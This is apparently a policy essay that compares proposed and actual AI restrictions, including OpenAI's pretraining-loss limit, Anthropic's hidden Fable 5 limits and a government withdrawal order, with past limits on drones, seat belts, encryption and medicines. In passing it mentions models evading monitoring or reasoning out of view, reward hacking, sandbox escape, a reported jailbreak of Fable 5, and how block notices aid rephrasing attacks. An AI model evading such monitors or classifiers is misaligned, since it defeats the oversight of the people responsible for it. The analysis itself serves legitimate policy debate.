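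Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But loss measures a model only after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. The Chinese outlet IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported the figures he used to show how much this omission matters. The capability scores combine results from many tests.

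| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that such a rule would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what its developers want. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, noted that Anthropic also worried that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

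Kaplan would combine measures including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He conceded that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where people could check it, which supports OpenAI's concern about monitoring.

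Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, supported a limit despite its flaws. A company could cheat, for example, with a model that gives the letter Z no chance of appearing. The model's perplexity would be infinite if the test contained a Z, however capable it was otherwise. They think auditors would catch a trick this crude, though subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. They were more worried that unused discoveries would pile up during a pause, and that somebody would steal them or use them all at once when it ended. They still expected a limit to gain time, and a first standard could be improved later.

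A limit based on the amount of computing used in training would probably be worse. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is the threshold in California's 2025 law on the most capable models. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity for the related reason that much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

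Sceptics doubt that the proposal would bind anyone. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Constantin noted that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes is right about the text because it lacks those details, but limits that change can still be binding. Inspectors could hold a company to this year's limit even if next year's is looser.

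Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the training begin. The post accepts that there was a delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to go ahead. Anthropic also exempts safety research from its new 14-day wait before using a model to build the next one, and it decides what counts as safety research. The same problem would affect the 60- to 90-day wait that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require, unless outsiders could check it.

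Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, doubts that companies can reach human-level intelligence by scaling up language models. Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* reports his argument that a four-year-old has taken in nearly 100 terabytes of visual information, compared with roughly 60 terabytes of text for a large model, and learns from it how the physical world works. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would give up almost nothing, because nobody could build it this way. A limit on perplexity would still hold back ordinary improvements, so his doubts are a stronger objection to OpenAI's measure than to its aim. They also don't remove the danger, since an agent can break out of a sandbox without understanding the physical world as well as a child does.

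## Drones, cars, encryption and medicines compared

Nobody yet knows how agreed limits on AI would hold up, because none exist. But governments and companies have restricted other dual-use products for decades, and some later dropped the restrictions, so we can compare what happened with and without them. None of these products is very similar to AI. The comparisons are most useful for testing common assumptions, such as that effective restrictions survive or that their effects will be visible in the statistics.

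### Drones

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the small drones Americans fly, began building geofencing software into its drones in 2013. The software compares a drone's position with a map of sensitive places. By 2018 the map had four kinds of zone. In a warning zone, the pilot saw a notice. In an enhanced warning zone, the pilot had to dismiss the notice before flying. Only a pilot with a verified DJI account could unlock an authorisation zone, and a restricted zone stayed closed unless DJI unlocked it. The first two zones relied on user-facing tools, the third on verified access and the fourth on a capability restriction.

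On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its American map with one from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and turned the restricted zones into enhanced warning zones, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted* (2025). Pilots could now dismiss the warning and fly over an airport, a nuclear power plant or a wildfire, although this remained illegal.

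DJI pointed out that aviation law makes the pilot responsible and that regulators had never required geofences. They had instead chosen Remote ID, a signal that works like a number plate and lets the authorities trace a drone's operator. Another of its reasons was that the blocks delayed honest users. A pilot could get instant approval from the FAA to fly near an airport, but then had to wait for DJI staff to review a separate request. Police and fire departments faced the same wait in emergencies. DJI's former head of policy, Brendan Schulman, criticised the change and said there was substantial evidence that geofencing had made aviation safer.

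Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, used a radio receiver to record DJI drones in Tampa, Florida, over 19 days in early 2018. Of 258 detections, none were in restricted zones, two were in authorisation zones and 129 were in enhanced warning zones, where the pilots had dismissed a warning. Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing works only if it restricts flight.

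That conclusion goes a little too far. The data left out pilots who heeded a warning and stayed on the ground, so the study can't show how many people warnings deterred. Flying in a warning zone was also often legal. The result for restricted zones is impressive, but finding none in 258 detections is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and the uncertainty is larger than that because the detections came from only 77 drones. Nobody knows how many of those pilots would have entered a restricted zone if DJI had let them.

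### What the drone counts show

If the geofence had been keeping many drones away from airports, sightings should have risen after January 2025 and stayed high. Reports to the FAA from pilots, the public and the police rose at first but then fell back. The Debrief found 411 reports near airports in the first three months of 2025, up from 327 a year earlier, but there were only 320 in the same months of 2026, according to Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*. The increase in that title, from 320 in the first quarter of 2026 to 601 in the second, is seasonal, and the second quarter of 2025 had 617.

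Annual totals from ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026) can be compared without seasonal effects. The result depends heavily on which periods we compare.

| Periods compared | Before the change | After the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March, 2024 and 2025 | 327 | 411 | +26% |
| January to March, 2024 and 2026 | 327 | 320 | −2% |
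| All of 2024 and all of 2025 | 1,674 | 1,859 | +11% |
| All of 2024 and the year to June 2026 | 1,674 | 1,757 | +5% |

Growth in the number of drones could easily explain a rise of 5%. Public alarm about mysterious lights over New Jersey in late 2024 probably also made people quicker to report drones early the next year. Reports averaged 188 a month in the first nine months of 2017, when DJI's blocks were in force, compared with 155 a month in 2025.

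Sightings are also a poor measure of what the geofence prevented. In June 2026 an airline pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near New York's Kennedy airport, but inspectors found no damage. A report from Newark described a drone at 16,000 feet. DJI's software capped its drones at 1,640 feet when Wallace and colleagues did their study, so reports like these probably concern other aircraft, altered drones or mistakes. The airport figures are therefore too crude to show whether removing the blocks did harm.

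The wildfire figures are more worrying. Firefighting aircraft have to land or leave when a drone appears, because a collision could bring down the aircraft. The Interior Department (2026) recorded 53 drone incursions at wildfires in 2025, 44 of which interfered with or threatened aerial firefighting. UPR's *Drone incursions over the Spokane fires are the latest example* (2026) puts the same federal count at 23 in 2021 and 19 in 2026 up to 20 July. SAN's *Drones forced firefighting aircraft to stop efforts 10 times in 2024* (2024) reported a yearly average of 23 and a record of 41, set in 2016.

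The US Forest Service, which counts differently, reported 218 drone sightings in 2025, against 125 over the seven earlier years, in an article carried by the military's media service DVIDS (2026). But 184 of the 218 came from two Los Angeles fires that started on 7 January, six days before DJI's change. After a collision there, the FBI and local agencies brought in equipment that detects a drone as soon as someone turns it on, and made 49 detections and interceptions in one day. Without those two fires, the 2025 count is 34, still nearly twice the earlier average of about 18 a year.

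*If You Fly, We Can't* (Magill, 2026) reports that the Forest Service had recorded 67 drone incursions that year by late August. Officials detected more than 21 around Spokane, Washington, on a single day that month. Better detection and fires closer to cities could account for much of the increase, but removing the blocks may also have contributed. A fair test would compare DJI drones with other makes at the same fires, and nobody seems to have published one.

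The collision happened on 9 January 2025, four days before the change, so it can't be evidence against the change, but it does show a weakness of the blocks. A drone weighing under 250 grams damaged the wing of a firefighting plane, and the repairs cost at least $65,000. Courthouse News reported that the drone pilot's lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofence and it had failed. If that is true, the block made him less careful, because he assumed that flying was allowed wherever the drone would fly. Similarly, people could assume that whatever a chatbot answers is safe if it usually refuses dangerous requests.

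An FAA-funded study of drone traffic, ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), predicted that removing the blocks would increase incursions. Its data end in November 2024, so it didn't measure the effect. The study does show that the alternatives were weak. In April 2025 only about 40% of American drone registrations included Remote ID. Receivers could pick up the signal from about ten miles at most, and the authorities had no single network for collecting these signals. The FAA can fine a pilot up to $75,000 per violation, but announced fines for only 18 operations between 2023 and 2025. Officials in Oregon couldn't identify any of the pilots behind five incursions at one fire in August 2026.

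DJI would have done better to open zones automatically for anyone with FAA approval than to keep the old blocks or drop them. Pilots would then not have had to apply twice. DJI could also have kept a hard block around wildfires, where almost nobody except the emergency services has a good reason to fly.

Drones resemble AI in that one dominant company decided how to restrict a product, and the restriction fell hardest on professionals. But drone software can decide whether to block a flight mostly from the drone's location, whereas a chatbot can't determine an email's purpose. The geofence was therefore far more targeted than most AI filters can be. Most offending drone pilots also seem careless or ignorant of the rules. A block easily stops them, and even a warning stops some, but someone planning a crime has a reason to look for a way around both.

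### Cars

American cars had seat belts by the late 1960s, but most people didn't wear them. Regulators first tried a buzzer and a light, then required most 1974 models to have an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it. Even a dog or a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting, because the sensor couldn't distinguish either from a person.

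The interlock nevertheless worked better than the buzzer. The road-injury researcher Leon Robertson found in 1975 that about 59% of drivers wore belts in cars with the interlock, compared with 28% in the previous year's models, which had a buzzer and light. If a belt cuts the risk of death by 45%, the usual American estimate for people in the front seats of cars, this increase would prevent about 16% of their deaths. (The risk falls from 1 − 0.45 × 0.28 = 0.874 of the unbelted risk to 1 − 0.45 × 0.59 = 0.735.) The calculation assumes that people who wear belts crash as often as people who don't. About two in five drivers still got round the interlock.

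Congress repealed the seat-belt interlock rule in October 1974, about a year after the first cars with interlocks went on sale. It also barred regulators from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Congress lifted the limit on buzzers in 2012, but regulators still can't require an interlock.

For a decade nothing effective replaced it, and in the early 1980s only about 14% of Americans wore belts. In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear them. Many people resented belt laws too, and voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed theirs in 1986, though both states passed new ones within ten years. Nationally, belt use rose to about 42% in 1987, 71% in 2000 and 91% in 2024.

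Enforcement explains a good deal of the rise in seat belt use. In a 2001 review of the research, Dinh-Zarr and colleagues found that belt laws typically raised use by 33 percentage points. Laws that let police stop a driver for this offence alone raised it by 14 points more than laws that required another reason for the stop. North Carolina's campaign of publicised police checks, which began in 1993, raised use there from about 65% to 81%. Norms changed as well, and fastening a belt is now a habit for most people. The laws and the habit developed together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

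Law and norms therefore achieved more than the interlock had, but they took a generation. Well over 200,000 people died unbelted in American cars and light trucks in the decade between the repeal and the first state law. Dropping the restriction did harm, even though a milder approach eventually worked better.

The European Union has required every new car sold there since July 2024 to have intelligent speed assistance, which reads the speed limit from signs or a map. Manufacturers can have it warn the driver with a sound or vibration, push back against the accelerator, or slow the car. Drivers can override it by pressing harder on the accelerator and can switch it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. This makes it a much stronger default than Instagram's reminder to take a break.

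The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, predicted that the technology would cut road deaths by a fifth. Testing this prediction will take years, because only about one car in 25 on Europe's roads is new each year. Two years after the rule took full effect, about 8% of cars would have the device because of it. Even if it cut deaths in those cars by a fifth, total deaths would fall by less than 2%, which is smaller than the normal variation from year to year. The device also misreads some signs, and drivers who get many false warnings have a reason to switch it off every morning.

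The seat-belt interlock gave false alarms for much the same reason AI classifiers do. Its sensor detected weight and couldn't tell whether a person was in the seat, just as a classifier that detects words about exploits can't tell what the user intends. But the interlock was hard to defend on Mill's principle because a driver who doesn't wear a belt mostly endangers himself, whereas most AI restrictions aim to protect other people. Police can also see an unfastened belt through a windscreen, while few people see what somebody asks a chatbot. The combination of law, enforcement and social pressure that eventually changed drivers' behaviour would therefore be weaker against AI misuse.

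### Encryption

Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. It protects both bank customers and criminals. During the Cold War, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so sending it abroad required an arms export licence. Until the late 1990s, the only encryption software that companies could easily export had short keys, typically 40 bits long.

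A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 a student in California found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying possible values on about 250 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find on the same computers. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group for digital rights, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Export-grade encryption therefore protected foreign customers only from attackers who lacked money or determination.

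The government's second measure was key escrow, in which somebody keeps a spare key for the police. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip for telephones. Each chip had its own key. Two government agencies would each hold half of it and release their halves to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. Buying a phone with the chip was voluntary.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how to use the Clipper chip's encryption without giving the police access. Each call had to include a block of data that let the police identify the right key. The receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data. A random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, so a computer could generate blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. Almost nobody outside the government bought Clipper phones,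 and the government dropped the plan within a few years.

Export controls also produced absurd results. The State Department let anyone export a book containing the source code for several encryption programs, but refused permission for a disk with the same code. When the programmer Phil Zimmermann published PGP, a free program for encrypting email, copies reached the internet and spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on a T-shirt, which appears in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

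Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case before more judges, but the government relaxed the rules before those judges decided it. Since January 2000, companies have been able to export ordinary commercial encryption of any strength to most countries after a one-time review.

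The United States relaxed its export controls on encryption partly because of court losses, but also because American software companies were losing sales and foreign buyers had plenty of alternatives. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. The controls did little to reduce risk, because a foreign criminal who couldn't buy American software could buy or download something just as good.

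Early evidence didn't support officials' fear that encryption would stop police from listening to criminals. The federal courts' wiretap report for 2000 listed 22 wiretaps in which investigators encountered encryption, and they could still read the messages in all of them. The first such failures, four in total, appeared in the report for 2012. These figures leave out cases in which police didn't try a wiretap because they knew it would fail, and encryption on phones has become far more common since. But officials have also overstated the problem. The FBI claimed in 2017 that it couldn't open almost 7,800 phones, and admitted the next year that it had counted many of them more than once. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

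Some of the harm people feared from encryption did happen. Thousands of criminals used EncroChat, a network of encrypted phones, to arrange drug deals and killings. French and Dutch police broke into it in 2020, and Europol later counted more than 6,500 arrests as a result. In this case police could intervene later, without weakening everyone else's phones, but they can't rely on always finding a way to do so.

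Strong encryption has brought enormous benefits, though nobody can measure them precisely. Online shopping, banking and private messaging all depend on it. The export controls left weaknesses that outlasted them by 15 years. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many web browsers and servers into using the old export-grade keys, which programmers had never removed. About a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable at first. Key escrow would have created a similar danger. In 2024 the US government revealed that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies, including systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps, and officials advised people at risk to use encrypted messaging.

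Opponents of AI restrictions cite encryption most readily. The comparison fits open-weight models well, since anyone can copy software and foreign developers supply alternatives. It fits less well in other ways. Encryption is mainly a defence, and a customer's bank account is safer when everyone's software is strong, but a model that writes working exploits helps attackers as directly as defenders. Also, anyone with a textbook could write an encryption program, while only a few companies can train the most capable AI models. Those companies can therefore withhold an ability for months, which the US government never managed with encryption once the mathematics was public. Encryption also shows why it can be dangerous to weaken a defence on purpose, whereas the companies that recently found cryptographic weaknesses with AI kept them secret to protect the defence.

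### Paracetamol

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is a safe painkiller at normal doses, but an overdose can destroy the liver. In September 1998 the British government limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops, and the packs also carried warnings. The limit works like a rate limit on a chatbot, because buyers can still get more tablets but have to make the effort of going to another shop. The milder alternative was to rely on the warnings alone.

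In *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths and liver transplant activity in England and Wales*, Hawton and colleagues (2013) used an interrupted time series. They projected the trend in deaths from before the law and compared it with actual deaths up to the end of 2009. They estimated 17 fewer deaths a quarter on average, a fall of 43%, or about 765 fewer deaths over eleven and a quarter years. The 95% interval ran from 9 to 25 fewer deaths a quarter, or roughly 400 to 1,100 in all. Registrations for liver transplants after paracetamol poisoning also fell, by 61%, but the number of transplants did not clearly fall.

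With this method, anything else that changed at about the same time can look like an effect of the law. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, agreed that paracetamol deaths had fallen. But they found that deaths from other drugs and suicides by non-drug methods had fallen too, so they doubted that the pack limit was the cause. In the 2013 study, Hawton's group found that their estimate barely changed when they allowed for trends in other poisonings and in suicide generally. That answers much of the objection but not all of it, because these comparisons are imperfect and no part of England or Wales kept the old packs.

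A restriction that burdens everyone very slightly can be worthwhile even if most of its apparent benefit turns out to have other causes. Suppose that smaller packs of medicine cost 20 million households an average of 50 pence a year in money and extra trips, or £10 million in total. If they prevent 68 deaths a year, that is about £147,000 per death prevented, or about £590,000 if the true effect is only a quarter of the estimate. Both figures are well below the roughly £2 million that the British government uses when it decides whether a road improvement that would prevent one death is worth building.

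Small obstacles to buying medicine matter because many overdoses are impulsive, and people often use what they already have at home. Someone who has to visit several shops has time to change their mind. Similar obstacles could also reduce some AI harms, such as a teenager making a fake nude in a moment of anger. They would do little against a fraud gang, which can spread its work over many accounts.

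### Pseudoephedrine

That weakness appeared in the US, where criminals used pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant, to make methamphetamine. A 2006 federal law moved medicines containing it behind the counter, set daily and monthly purchase limits, and made buyers show identification and sign a logbook. People with colds could still get it without a prescription, so the law was closer to Mill's poison register than to a ban.

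Police found about 24,000 methamphetamine labs and dump sites in 2004, when states were beginning to impose such limits, and about 7,000 in 2007. By 2010 the number had risen to about 15,000, according to the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress. Methamphetamine makers had switched to a simpler method that suited small batches and recruited groups of people who each bought the legal maximum from several pharmacies.

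*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014) compared states that restricted pseudoephedrine sales at different times. The restrictions cut the number of labs in a state by 36%, but the study found no clear effect on methamphetamine use, price or purity. Large suppliers, mostly in Mexico, had replaced the lost supply. When Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine too, they switched to other ingredients. American deaths from overdoses involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants rose from fewer than 2,000 a year in the late 2000s to more than 30,000 in 2022, though many of those people had also taken fentanyl.

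In 1995 the US government shut down two companies that supplied much of the raw material for methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price in California more than tripled and related hospital admissions fell by about half. The price returned to normal within four months, and the other effects had mostly disappeared after 18 months. An AI restriction that attackers can evade may likewise only delay them.

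Whether the 2006 law succeeded depends on its aim. It failed to curb drug use but did some good against home labs, which caught fire, poisoned children and left toxic waste in rented houses. The Canadian courts' requirement that a restriction have a specific aim is useful because a government that defended the law as "fighting drugs" could claim credit for fewer labs while drug use got worse.

The law also caused harm that hardly anyone noticed for years. Manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine in many of the cold medicines on open shelves with phenylephrine, which doesn't require a logbook. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration's advisers concluded unanimously that oral phenylephrine doesn't relieve a blocked nose, and the agency proposed removing it from such medicines the next year. For more than 15 years, customers who avoided the counter had often been buying something that didn't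 work. People whom an AI system diverts to a weaker model can be harmed in the same way, because even those who know about the switch may not realise how much worse the weaker model's answer is.

### Why some restrictions lasted

| Restriction | What it achieved | Who bore the burden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Roughly doubled belt use in new cars | Every driver, on every trip | Congress repealed it after about a year |
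| Encryption export controls | Little, since foreign products were available | Software companies and their foreign customers | The government largely lifted them in 2000 |
| Key escrow | Almost nothing | The few who bought the phones | The government abandoned it |
| Drone geofence | Probably kept out careless pilots | Mostly professional pilots | DJI replaced it with warnings in 2025 |
| Paracetamol pack limit | Probably prevented several hundred deaths | Every buyer, very slightly | Still in force |
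| Pseudoephedrine limits | Fewer home labs, no clear fall in drug use | People with colds, a few times a year | Still in force |

Effectiveness doesn't explain which restrictions survived. The seat-belt interlock worked as its designers intended but lasted about a year, while limits on pseudoephedrine sales have lasted two decades without any clear effect on drug use. Whether a restriction survived or was repealed is therefore poor evidence of whether it was proportionate.

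The burden on each honest user explains more. Someone with a headache loses a few seconds buying a second pack, and someone with a cold can show a driving licence and leave with the medicine. A driver whose car wouldn't start had no such way around the restriction, and neither did a software company that couldn't get an export licence. Geofenced drone pilots had one, but it could be too slow to be useful. This is a good reason for AI developers to make verified access quick. A pharmacy checks identity while the customer waits, whereas Anthropic aims to answer professional attack testers in two weeks.

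Belt laws have survived almost everywhere, although they too burden every driver on every trip. Unlike the interlock, they let a driver start the car in an emergency or with a dog in the front seat, and the penalty is usually a modest fine. They also came with years of publicity and policing that made wearing a belt normal, whereas the interlock was imposed all at once on people who didn't yet accept belts.

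It also matters how many people a restriction annoys and whether they can fight back. Restrictions on cars affect tens of millions of drivers, who can vote. Restrictions on encryption first affected a small group of programmers, but they could challenge the rules in court on free-speech grounds, and a rich industry took up their cause. People with colds never organised against restrictions on medicines, and most didn't know that the pills left on the open shelf didn't work.

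For AI, this means the restrictions most likely to disappear are those that irritate the general public, whether or not they work. For example, when Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology interruptions, the change mostly helped students and patients and left virologists blocked. There may be good reasons to keep blocking virologists, but a restriction that burdens a few thousand specialists can more easily remain after its justification is gone than one that burdens every driver in the country.

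## Who decides, and how a restriction is reviewed

When a restriction burdens only a small group, whether anybody reconsiders it depends mostly on the procedures of the company or government behind it.

A restriction can be the right one and still be unjustified because of how it was decided. Suppose a developer blocks some kind of request without telling anyone, and happens to be right about the danger. Honest users blocked by mistake can't complain, and nobody outside can check the evidence or notice when the danger has passed. The developer would have done the same if it had been wrong. Users then have no reason to accept the restriction except trust in the developer, which is unlikely to discover its own mistakes.

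### Procedural conditions

Five conditions help other people find such mistakes:

1. Public reasons. Whoever imposes the restriction publishes the rule, the harm it should prevent and the kind of evidence behind it. Otherwise nobody can judge whether a milder measure would have worked.
2. Notice. The people affected learn that the restriction applies to them, if possible before it takes effect.
3. Appeal. Someone other than the original decision-maker can change the decision.
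4. Outside checking. People who gain nothing from the restriction can examine the evidence for it.
5. An expiry or review date. The restriction ends unless the decision-maker justifies it again.

A developer needs to know the reasons for a restriction to appeal it effectively. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that a developer "cannot meaningfully challenge a determination it does not understand".

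Expiry dates matter because the justification for restricting AI can disappear quickly. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that it ends, for example because a rival releases an equally capable model. The chance that it ends within a year is then 72% (1 − 0.9¹²). With a review every three months, an unjustified restriction would last three months at most, if the reviewer recognised the change.

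When a chatbot declines to write a joke, a visible refusal and a button for reporting mistakes are enough, because the user loses little and can go elsewhere. All five conditions should apply when a government withdraws a product from everyone. In an emergency, the government may have to act first, but it can still publish its reasons and hear an appeal within days.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it promised to tell users about each fallback to a weaker model. But for requests about advanced AI development, such as help with the infrastructure for training large models, Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's answers worse without showing users any sign of it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document of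 safety information. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic was concerned that AI could speed up its own development until people lost control of it. Its terms restricted such work, but it argued that the model itself had to enforce the limit, because terms alone are least effective against the developers most willing to break them.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that a company could quietly take away tools he used for work. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities would slow research on diseases such as cancer. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the filters were already affecting its work on running models efficiently (Futurism). Sayash Kapoor told the Wall Street Journal that this was one of the first times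 an AI company's guardrail had met with "uniform disdain", and that much of the anger was justified (Mint).

Others told the Journal that silent limits would make the model's abilities harder to evaluate. This may be the most serious objection, because it concerns safety as well as fairness. Suppose outside testers run 200 AI research tasks on Fable 5, and the hidden limit cuts its success rate from 60% to 30% on 40 of them. They would measure an overall success rate of 54% instead of 60%, and underestimate the ability that had worried Anthropic.

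Anthropic apologised and changed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." It would now visibly send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, as it does in cybersecurity and biology, and give software developers a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

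### When secrecy is justified

Anthropic also said it hid the limit so that it could release the model sooner with very few false alarms. Its reasoning was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower.

Telling users when a classifier has blocked a request does make evasion easier. If the classifier misses one rephrasing in twenty, someone who is told about every block needs about twenty attempts on average, and knows when one has succeeded. Without notices, they have to judge from the answers whether an attempt worked.

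However, AI engineers are unusually good at judging those answers because they run the code and measure the results. A well-funded laboratory could also compare Fable 5's work with another model's. A student whom the filter caught by mistake would be more likely to conclude that the idea was bad. The secrecy was therefore least effective against the people Anthropic most wanted to stop.

Hiding the restriction also concealed errors. People didn't know when they were affected, so nobody outside Anthropic could test its claim of very few false alarms. By contrast, biologists complained about the visible biology filter as soon as it appeared, and Anthropic later narrowed it.

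American export controls are a precedent for publishing a rule while keeping the detection method secret. De Mooy points out that the United States long published its control thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, but kept its assessment methods classified. The thresholds told companies which products needed a licence.

Notice can also come later when immediate notice would defeat the purpose. American police don't warn a suspect about a wiretap, but a judge has to approve it beforehand, and the people named in the order normally get notice within 90 days after it ends. A developer that secretly monitors accounts for signs of an attack could accept similar conditions, with an outside auditor in place of the judge. Secretly weakening answers is harder to defend, because an honest user may rely on a bad answer before any notice arrives.

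### A company that restricts what it sells

Anthropic sells Fable 5 and competes with many of the people whose requests it was weakening, while its own researchers could still use its best models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Will Brown of the AI start-up Prime Intellect felt Anthropic was telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research.

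None of this proves that Anthropic acted for commercial reasons. Safety and profit favoured the same policy, so outsiders couldn't tell which was the reason for it. Companies also have reasons to restrict too little, as when X still let paying customers use Grok to undress women in images. Outsiders therefore need to check both decisions to restrict and decisions not to, even when a company means well.

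One useful test is whether the company imposing a restriction also accepts it. According to Fortune, Jeremy Howard proposed the reverse of Anthropic's policy. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, but everyone else could. He thought the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing.

Howard's claim is too strong, because a rival could use the model to catch up with its maker and then overtake it. The proposal would also help the careless developers whom Anthropic feared. But Howard is right that if AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, it is inconsistent to exempt the company with the strongest model and the most computing power.

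### The order to withdraw Fable 5

Governments can check companies, but they can also break the same conditions. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. The order ruled out compulsory licensing and created no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

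At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that led it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Such "is informed" letters are private and impose an export licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

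David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to get round Fable 5's safeguards. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the result could be a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

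The legal basis was also uncertain. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) considered this a plausible basis for controlling a model's weights but doubted that using a model over the internet is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

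The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines Commerce's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreign nationals everywhere. It didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

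Anthropic had strong reason to settle instead. It had recently filed for a stock-market listing, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered it. A company in that position may not press its customers' objections.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity, according to the German broadcaster DW. He kept the right to reimpose them. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) criticizes the settlement for leaving no published standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. It warns that companies may disclose less about their weaknesses if doing so can lead to a recall.

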